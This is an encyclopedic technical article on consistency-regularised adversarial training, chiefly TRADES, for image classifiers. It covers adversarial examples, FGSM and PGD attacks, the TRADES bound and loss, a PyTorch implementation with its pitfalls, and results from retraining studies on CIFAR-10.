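# Consistency-regularised adversarial training and its robustness under strong attacks

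## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the idea of consistency

Consistency-regularised adversarial training is a family of methods for training classifiers that an attacker cannot easily fool. An ordinary neural network may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. These methods add a penalty to the training loss when the network's outputs on the original and the altered copy differ. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced the best-known of them, TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Some models trained this way kept most of their reported robustness when researchers attacked them harder, and others lost nearly all of it. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing exactly what the penalty measures and what the attack does.

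### Adversarial examples and the attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to look for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found a barely visible one for every sample on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.

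*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small perturbations can fool a network. Take a linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output moves by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$ even though each input still shifts by only $\epsilon$, and even a tiny colour image has thousands of inputs. Random noise has little effect because its contributions to the output mostly cancel. Theorists still study how general this weakness is, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

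A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that without a threat model, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial experiment would.

An attack may be untargeted (any wrong label will do) or targeted (the attacker wants one particular wrong label). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$ and the targeted goal as $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $C$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label and $y^*$ the attacker's target label.

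Capability usually means the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Most work on these methods uses the maximum norm, which lets the attacker choose any $x'$ with $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice for small colour images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which papers also write as 8 or 0.031. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified a budget of this kind by noting that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A budget of 8/255 is well above that limit. The only justification for it is that people still see the same object, so it is best treated as a convention that lets results be compared.

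A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and trained weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has no such access. Terminology varies for the cases in between. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls an attacker who can only query the model "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for one who builds examples on a substitute model and hopes that they transfer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that evaluations usually use the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks.

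Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a particular attack, and it should be reported with the name of that attack. True robustness would require a correct label at every point within the perturbation budget, but an attack tries only some of those points. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

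Four collections of labelled colour photographs supply most of the results in this field:

| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224 |

With three colour channels, a CIFAR image holds 3,072 numbers that the attacker may alter, and a cropped ImageNet photograph holds 150,528.

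### Outputs, loss and the PGD attack

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of (1.95, 0.69, 0) become probabilities of roughly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the classifier predicts the first class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the true class. If the first class is right, the loss here is 0.36. If a perturbation changes the output to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the loss rises to 0.92 and the prediction changes to the second class.

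Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker raises it by adjusting the image, and the same backpropagation that supplies the one gradient supplies the other. The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of the images. But one full-length step finds the worst point only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget.

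Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, with the weights held fixed.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any pixel that has gone beyond $\epsilon$ from its clean value to the edge of the budget. Implementations also keep it within the valid range of brightness.
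5. Repeat from the second step, $K$ times in all.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with the value 100 might start at a random value of 105. If its gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless later changes elsewhere in the image reverse its gradient, in which case it can move back down. A single-step attack doesn't allow this. The number in the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, write the general case as PGD-K and allow a start at either the clean image or a slightly noisy copy.

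### PGD adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on the attacker's images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images, and the error of an MNIST network under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole undertaking into one objective:

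$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is training, which changes the weights to reduce this highest loss, averaged over images. In practice, each update runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces them with the perturbed versions, and takes an ordinary training step with the true labels. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small enough, no permitted perturbation could make the model misclassify those images.

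PGD only approximates the inner maximum, because the loss of a deep network is far from concave in its input. Mądry and colleagues defended its use with experiments. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, it reached many different local maxima, but the loss at those maxima was nearly always similar. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They also appealed to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient taken at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem, but acknowledged that its conditions do not strictly hold for networks with non-smooth units and an approximate maximum. The conjecture concerned the networks they examined, so it does not justify assuming that PGD works equally well against a model trained with some other loss.

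Their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps during training, are now history as a record but still show how much a robust accuracy depends on the attack:

| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD-7 | a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| PGD-7 | an independently trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | the model itself | 56.1% |
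| PGD-7 | the model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | the model itself | 45.8% |

Every row describes the same weights. Someone who tested only with transferred examples from an ordinary network would have reported a nearly invulnerable classifier.

Mądry and colleagues also found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. A defence can therefore look strong against the attack used in training but fail against others, a pattern that recurs with consistency losses.

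### Comparing the two outputs

PGD adversarial training compares the output on the perturbed image with the label. The consistency methods compare it with the output on the clean image. For that they need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Take the clean output $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the perturbed output $q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ from above. Then

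$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.21$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With the arguments exchanged the result is about 0.23. The order matters, and a description of a loss that leaves it out is incomplete.

When $p$ is a label that puts all its probability on the true class, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ equals the cross-entropy $-\ln q_y$. A consistency term therefore uses the clean output as the target for the perturbed output, just as adversarial training uses the label.

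Consistency training changes the target because a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the image correctly until the attacker moves it across a decision boundary. In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues write the robust error as the sum of these two parts, the natural error and the boundary error. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the natural error is 12.7% and the error under PGD-20 is 54.2%, so about 41.5 percentage points come from images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A loss on perturbed images and true labels combines both errors. A consistency term addresses only the boundary error, and its weight, beta in TRADES, can be adjusted separately from the clean loss.

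The idea is older than TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) used it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* to help classifiers generalise better from few labels, rather than to defend against attacks, and developed the method further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). The method penalises the KL divergence between the model's current output on an input and its output on the same input after the small perturbation that changes the output most. It is called "virtual" because the current output stands in for the label. The penalty needs no true label, so it also applies to unlabelled images.

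A gradient search for that perturbation can't start at the clean image, because the two outputs are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues first move a tiny distance in a random direction, then take the gradient at that point and scale it up to the full perturbation budget. Any consistency method that uses gradients to search for the worst divergence needs a similar first step away from the clean image.

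On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, virtual adversarial training had a test error of 14.87% on clean images, compared with 18.56% for the same penalty with random perturbations. Miyato and colleagues also found that their networks resisted perturbations from their own procedure better than ordinary networks did, but this did not measure robust accuracy under PGD.

### When agreement amounts to robustness

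A classifier can be perfectly consistent without being accurate. If it gives the same output for every image, its consistency term is exactly zero, but its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to adversarially train networks that were too small, some did end up predicting one fixed class. Consistency methods for labelled data therefore keep a term that ties the outputs to the labels.

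It also matters which copies of an image the outputs agree on. For the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier regularisation method that makes the second copy by adding random Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 94.64%, but its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 was 0.15%. Agreement under random noise gave almost no protection against an attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation, as the first MNIST experiments would suggest.

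The divergence a prediction can tolerate without changing depends on how confident the clean output is. For the clean output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the smallest divergence that makes another class as probable as the first is about 0.147 nats, reached at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). If the worst divergence within the perturbation budget is below that, the prediction cannot change. For a less confident output such as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the threshold is less than 0.002 nats. An average consistency loss of 0.05 could therefore belong to a model that keeps its confident predictions under attack but changes many of the others.

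Agreement between outputs amounts to robustness when the clean prediction is correct and the outputs stay close enough to preserve it at every point within the perturbation budget. Nobody can check every point, and training lowers the divergence at the points its own attack finds. If training has made the gradients misleading (gradient masking), that attack may find only harmless points. Evaluating such a model therefore means testing whether its outputs still agree at the points a stronger attack finds.

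## Writing the TRADES loss and running a training step

TRADES began as a theorem about binary classifiers. The loss used to train on CIFAR-10 has a similar form, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. Some of the choices that determine how well the method works appear only in code.

### From robust error to a trainable loss

In the two-class setting, Zhang and colleagues write the label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and let the network output a single score $f(x)$, whose sign is the prediction. The prediction is right when $f(x)y$ is positive. With $X'$ standing for any point within the budget $\epsilon$ of the image $X$, the three error rates are

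$$R_{nat}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0]$$

$$R_{rob}(f) = \Pr[\text{some } X' \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0]$$

$$R_{bdy}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and some } X' \text{ has } f(X)f(X') \le 0]$$

No image counts as both a natural error and a boundary error, and every successful attack is one or the other, so $R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$ holds exactly.

Gradient descent can't minimise these error rates directly. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues add that minimising the robust error rate is NP-hard in general, even with a perturbation budget of zero. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss $\phi(f(x)y)$ that has useful gradients and is large for wrong predictions and small for confident correct ones.

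A surrogate helps only if lowering it leads to the right predictions, and the formal version of this requirement is classification calibration. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an image like $x$ has the label $+1$. If the network gives it the score $a$, the expected loss is

$$\eta\,\phi(a) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-a)$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, the lowest possible expected loss is strictly higher when the network can only output scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. For example, with the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(1-a, 0)$, and $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.4. The best score that is not positive is 0, which gives an expected loss of 1. Failing to predict the more likely class therefore raises the expected loss by at least 0.6.

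The $\psi$-transform gives this gap as a function of $\theta = 2\eta - 1$, which measures how far the label is from a coin toss. (In general $\psi$ is the largest convex function that stays below the gap. For the four losses here it is the gap itself.)

| Loss | $\phi(a)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Gap at $\eta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(1-a, 0)$ | $\theta$ | 0.60 |
| Sigmoid | $1 - \tanh(a)$ | $\theta$ | 0.60 |
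| Exponential | $e^{-a}$ | $1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.20 |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-a})$ | $\frac{1-\theta}{2}\log_2(1-\theta) + \frac{1+\theta}{2}\log_2(1+\theta)$ | 0.28 |

The inverse, $\psi^{-1}$, takes the amount by which a network's surrogate loss exceeds the minimum and returns the largest excess in classification error compatible with that amount.

Theorem 3.1 combines the two error terms. Let $R_\phi(f)$ be the average surrogate loss on clean images, $R_\phi^*$ its lowest possible value, and $R_{nat}^*$ the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. For a non-negative, classification-calibrated $\phi$ with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and for any data distribution, any measurable $f$ and any $\lambda > 0$,

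$$R_{rob}(f) - R_{nat}^* \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\!\left(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\right)$$

The first term on the right covers the natural error and comes from older work on calibrated losses. The second covers the boundary error, and the proof derives it in three steps. First, it drops the condition that the clean prediction is correct, which can only make the probability larger. Next, it divides the product $f(X')f(X)$ by $\lambda$, which doesn't change its sign. Finally, it replaces the count of sign changes with $\phi$, which is at least 1 wherever the product is negative.

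Dropping that condition removes the label from the second term, so the term also penalises unstable predictions around images that the network gets wrong. The logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm to meet the requirement $\phi(0) \ge 1$. Deep-learning libraries use natural logarithms, which make the loss at zero 0.69, so the bound needs rescaling.

### What "tight" means in Theorem 3.2

Zhang and colleagues describe their upper bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. Theorem 3.2 makes this precise for losses where $\phi(a)$ goes to zero for large $a$, which include all four above. For any excess error between 0 and 1 and any positive tolerance $\xi$, there is a data distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ that give exactly that excess error and a surrogate loss within $\xi$ of the lowest value that Theorem 3.1 permits.

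The tightness result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof needs only one example and the one it uses is unusual. The data consist of two points whose more likely label is positive, and the classifier gives every input a negative score. It has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. All of its excess error is natural error, and a small enough $\lambda$ makes the second term of the bound negligible. The theorem establishes tightness for a classifier whose predictions no perturbation can change. It does not show how close the bound is for a network with a decision boundary near its data.

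Zhang and colleagues also measured both sides of the bound on a small convolutional network trained to separate the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST, with the hinge loss and a budget of 0.1. They approximated the maximum with a 20-step attack. For four values of $\lambda$, the right-hand side exceeded the left by 0.0059 to 0.0068, a gap they call very small. But the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the error. That is reasonably tight for a bound of this kind, though the task was nearly solved and the hinge loss has the simplest possible $\psi$.

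### From two classes to ten

Theorem 3.1 suggests training the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{X'}\phi\!\left(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\right)\right]$$

This already leaves out $\psi^{-1}$, which Zhang and colleagues omit for simplicity, relying on $\lambda$ to make up for it roughly. With the hinge loss, the omission changes nothing because $\psi^{-1}$ is the identity. With the logistic loss, $\psi^{-1}$ is steep near zero, so an excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with an excess error of almost 12 percentage points. A single constant can't reproduce that relation over its whole range.

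For more than two classes they replace $\phi$ with a multi-class loss $\mathcal{L}$ such as cross-entropy:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \max_{X'}\mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda\right]$$

The TRADES paper describes both this extension and the use of gradient steps to approximate the inner maximum as heuristics. In the binary version, $\lambda$ rescales the scores inside $\phi$, while in the extension it divides the whole term. The weight $\beta = 1/\lambda$ that users set is therefore an ordinary multiplier with no counterpart in Theorem 3.1.

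The second loss compares two probability distributions, the clean output $p$ and the perturbed output $q$. Their cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ plus the entropy of $p$, which measures how spread out $p$ is. Common implementations use the KL divergence alone. An attacker can't change the entropy of the clean output, so both versions lead to the same attack. The weight updates differ, because minimising the full cross-entropy also pushes clean outputs to be more confident. For the clean output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the perturbed output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the divergence is 0.21 nats and the entropy is 0.80, so including the entropy raises the loss from 0.21 to 1.01 nats.

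The KL version also loses the property the proof depends on. In the binary bound, every changed prediction contributes at least 1 to the second term. With KL, a divergence below 0.002 is enough to change the prediction when the clean output is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), and even less is enough when the output is closer to a tie. So no fixed multiplier turns the divergence into an upper bound on the number of changed predictions. In the README for their official code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that the loss in the second term should be classification-calibrated. This is sensible advice drawn from the binary theory, but the support for the multi-class loss is experimental.

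### The loss on one image

Written with the KL divergence, the TRADES loss for one image is

$$-\ln p_y \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

Suppose the first class is correct, the clean output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the attack has found a perturbed image with the output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The clean loss is 0.36 and the consistency term is 0.21. With $\beta = 6$ the total is

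$$0.357 + 6 \times 0.208 \approx 1.61$$

PGD adversarial training would compare the perturbed output with the label and report 0.92 for the same pair of outputs.

The totals of the two methods are not on a common scale, and even within TRADES the total can be misleading. Suppose another image of the first class has the output (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and no perturbation changes it. Its clean loss is 1.61 and its consistency term is zero, so its total is also 1.61. This image's prediction is stable but wrong, while the earlier image's is correct but fragile, so the two terms are worth logging separately during training.

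### One training step, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the TRADES paper alternates between attacking a batch and updating the weights:

1. Start with random weights or with those of a pretrained network.
2. Read a batch of $m$ labelled images.
3. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel.
4. Compute the divergence between the output on the clean image and the output on the copy, and take its gradient with respect to the copy's pixels.
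5. Move each pixel of the copy by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, then project the copy back to within $\epsilon$ of the clean image.
6. Repeat the previous two steps until the attack has taken $K$ steps.
7. Average the clean loss plus $\beta$ times the divergence over the batch, take the gradient with respect to the weights, and move the weights against it by the learning rate.
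8. Return to the second step with a new batch until training has converged.

PGD adversarial training follows the same steps as TRADES but differs in the starting noise, the quantity the attack increases, and the loss used to update the model.

The official code packages the attack and the loss as one function, `trades_loss`, which takes the place of the cross-entropy call in an ordinary PyTorch training loop. A compact version of such a function, for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, looks like this:

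```python
def consistency_loss(model, x, y, eps=0.031, alpha=0.007, steps=10, beta=6.0):
    model.eval()
    with torch.no_grad():
        p_fixed = F.softmax(model(x), dim=1)
    x_adv = x + 0.001 * torch.randn_like(x)
    for _ in range(steps):
        x_adv.requires_grad_(True)
        log_q = F.log_softmax(model(x_adv), dim=1)
        div = F.kl_div(log_q, p_fixed, reduction="sum")
        grad = torch.autograd.grad(div, x_adv)[0]
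        x_adv = x_adv.detach() + alpha * grad.sign()
        x_adv = torch.min(torch.max(x_adv, x - eps), x + eps).clamp(0, 1)

    model.train()
    logits = model(x)
    log_q = F.log_softmax(model(x_adv), dim=1)
    div = F.kl_div(log_q, F.softmax(logits, dim=1), reduction="batchmean")
    return F.cross_entropy(logits, y) + beta * div
```

The last call to `clamp` keeps the pixels within the valid range of brightness, a detail that Algorithm 1 omits.

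### Why the attack starts from noise and needs no label

Without the starting noise, the attack would do nothing. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the logits behind $q$ is $q - p$, which is zero at the clean image. All $K$ steps would therefore leave the image unchanged. The consistency term would stay at zero, which would look like perfect consistency in the log, but the model would be training only on clean images.

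PGD with cross-entropy does not have this problem, because its gradient with respect to the logits is $q$ minus the one-hot label, which is zero only when the network puts all its probability on the true class. For the perturbed output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and the TRADES gradient is (−0.3, 0.3, 0).

A standard deviation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The noise can be this small because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient moves the pixel by the full step. The direction of the first step is also useful, because close to the clean image the divergence is roughly quadratic in the perturbation and its gradient leans towards directions that change the output most. Miyato and colleagues used the same property in virtual adversarial training.

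Like the search in virtual adversarial training, the TRADES attack compares two outputs of the model and does not use the true class. When the model misclassifies an image, PGD searches for an even worse answer, whereas the TRADES attack searches for any large change in the output, and the largest may be towards the correct class. The consistency term then penalises the model for giving a better answer on the perturbed copy, and only the clean loss pulls it towards the label.

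### Direction, network mode and gradient flow

Zhang and colleagues allow either order for the two outputs in the consistency term of the multi-class formula. The usual implementation puts the clean output first, as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. This is easy to reverse by accident because PyTorch takes the arguments in the opposite order, with the logarithms of the perturbed probabilities first and the clean probabilities second, as the target. A user's attack loop in the forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1* uses this argument order, as does the TRADES attack in torchattacks, a library of adversarial attacks.

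In the running example, reversing the KL divergence changes the term only from 0.21 to 0.23, but the difference grows when the clean output is confident. For a clean output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a perturbed output of (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), the usual direction gives 0.62 and the reverse gives 1.57. A value of $\beta$ chosen for one direction therefore has a different effect in the other.

How the code averages the divergence can change the effective weight even more. PyTorch's default setting, `mean`, divides the sum by both the number of images and the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 that makes the consistency term ten times too small, so a nominal $\beta$ of 6 acts like 0.6. `batchmean` divides only by the number of images. Inside the attack, any of these settings works, because the sign of the gradient does not depend on its scale.

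The network's mode matters because batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using a mean and a variance, behave differently in training and evaluation. In training mode they compute both statistics from the current batch and update a running average of each, and in evaluation mode they use the stored averages. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the implementations of more than twenty methods and found that the TRADES code generates adversarial images in evaluation mode, whereas the code of Mądry and colleagues uses training mode. They recommend evaluation mode. In training mode, every intermediate image of a ten-step attack affects the running averages, which the finished model then uses on images of a different kind.

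They tested this on six architectures with PGD adversarial training. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Robust accuracy changed by no more than 0.34 points in either direction under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack. The network must return to training mode before the weight update, as it does halfway through the code above.

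In the update itself, Algorithm 1 takes the gradient of the whole loss with respect to the weights. Gradients therefore flow through the clean output as well as the perturbed one, which they do not do during the attack, where the clean output is a fixed target. The effect is visible in the running example. The label loss alone has the gradient (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) with respect to the clean logits, and since training moves against the gradient, it raises the logit of the correct class. The consistency term contributes

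$$\beta\, p_k\left(\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

to the logit of class $k$, which for $\beta = 6$ comes to about (1.47, −1.35, −0.13). The sum is (1.17, −1.15, −0.03). Considering the clean logits alone, the update makes the model less sure of the correct class on the clean image. The label loss prevails only if $\beta$ is below about 1.2. On the perturbed copy the consistency term has the opposite effect and raises the logit of the correct class, so the two outputs move towards each other.

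Detaching the clean output from the gradient computation at this point, as is common when an output serves as a target, removes the gradient that moves the clean prediction toward the adversarial one. This creates a different method, which may or may not be better, and results for TRADES do not automatically apply to it. The clean output therefore appears twice in the code above, once without gradients for the attack and once with them for the update.

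### Original settings and cost

For their main experiments Zhang and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10 | four convolutional and three fully connected layers |
| Budget $\epsilon$ | 0.031 | 0.3 |
| Attack step $\alpha$ | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Attack steps $K$ | 10 | 40 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Epochs stated in the paper | 100 | 100 |

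WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. Mądry and colleagues had used the same type of network. The main CIFAR-10 models are trained with a $\beta$ of 1 or 6, and the README gives 1 to 10 as the usable range.

With a step of 0.007, a pixel that starts near the centre of the budget reaches the edge in five steps and could cross from one edge to the other in nine. Ten steps are enough to reach any corner of the permitted region, with a little room for changes of direction. These values assume pixels between 0 and 1. If the data loader also standardises the images to zero mean and unit variance, the budget and the step need the same rescaling, or the normalisation must move inside the model.

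The TRADES paper describes training for 100 epochs, but Pang and colleagues found that the released code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. This early stopping matters because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so their robust accuracy on new images falls if training continues for long at the lower learning rate.

The attack dominates the cost. In passes of one batch through the network, an update with $K = 10$ takes:

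| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 11 | 11 |
| TRADES, clean output stored during the attack | 13 | 12 |
| TRADES, clean output recomputed at every attack step | 22 | 12 |

TRADES needs one more backward pass than PGD adversarial training because the update runs through both the clean and the perturbed images. These counts agree with Zhang and colleagues' remark that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than natural training. The last row describes the loop in the forum thread, which recomputes the clean output at every attack step. In evaluation mode with fixed weights, that output doesn't change, so torchattacks computes it once. Doing the same in a training loop saves nine forward passes per update without changing the result.

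Cutting the attack to a single step would save far more computation, but it is risky. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how robust accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within a few epochs of single-step training, while accuracy under the single-step attack climbs, sometimes above clean accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, plain FGSM training ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the paper's own single-step method, which adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss, reached 18.56%. However, that method trains on cross-entropy with true labels, so it is a faster form of PGD adversarial training, and the paper still uses TRADES as one of the slower methods that set the standard for robustness.

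### What happened when others retrained TRADES

By 2020, benchmarks had shown that PGD adversarial training with early stopping matched nearly all the methods proposed as improvements on it, including TRADES, although the TRADES code already stopped early. Pang and colleagues traced much of this puzzling result to settings that papers rarely discuss, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Different groups had used values of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, and TRADES used 0.0002.

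For PGD adversarial training on WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 49.45% to 56.60%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (85.87% and 86.07%). With smaller weight decay values, the network learned faster at first but overfitted sooner. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began did not close the gap, so the larger value does more than delay overfitting.

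They then retrained TRADES with nothing changed except weight decay. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, evaluation mode during the attack, and ReLU, the standard activation function:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 85.17% | 54.58% | 51.54% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 85.48% | 57.45% | 53.80% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 85.48% | 53.21% | 50.59% |
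| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.43% | 57.91% | 54.39% |

Pang and colleagues summarise the gain as 1 point of clean accuracy and 4 points under AutoAttack, but those figures are for the wider network. On WRN-34-10, the network in the original paper, the gains were 0.3 and 2.3 points. Across five random seeds, the retrained WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gain.

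The larger weight decay shows a smaller gain when the comparison is with the original model. With a budget of 0.031 and the original weight decay, the retrained network reached 51.85% under AutoAttack, more than a point below the 53.08% of the checkpoint that Zhang and colleagues released. The network with the larger weight decay averaged 54.28%, which is 1.2 points above the released checkpoint rather than the 2 to 4 points that the controlled comparison suggests. Even so, comparing a new method trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 against the released TRADES checkpoint credits the method with a gain that TRADES would also have made. A fair comparison needs a TRADES baseline trained with the same settings as the new method. Teymourian and colleagues use 0.0005 as the default in their 2026 experiments.

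The other settings mattered less for TRADES. Replacing ReLU with its smooth version, Softplus, raised AutoAttack accuracy on the small network ResNet-18 from 49.06% to 50.51%. On WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.08 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

For some choices Pang and colleagues report results only with PGD adversarial training, so their relevance to TRADES is a reasonable guess:

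- A batch size of 128 worked well, and larger batches needed a proportionally larger learning rate.
- Raising the learning rate or the budget gradually at the start of training made almost no difference.
- The optimiser Adam lost about 4.5 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 compared with stochastic gradient descent with momentum.
- Moderate label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to the others in the training labels, added 0.5 to 1 point. Pang and colleagues advise careful evaluation when using it, because label smoothing can mask gradients.
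- Using fewer attack steps early in training raised clean accuracy on ResNet-18 by 3 to 4 points and left PGD-10 accuracy within a point of the baseline, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by about 2 points or more.

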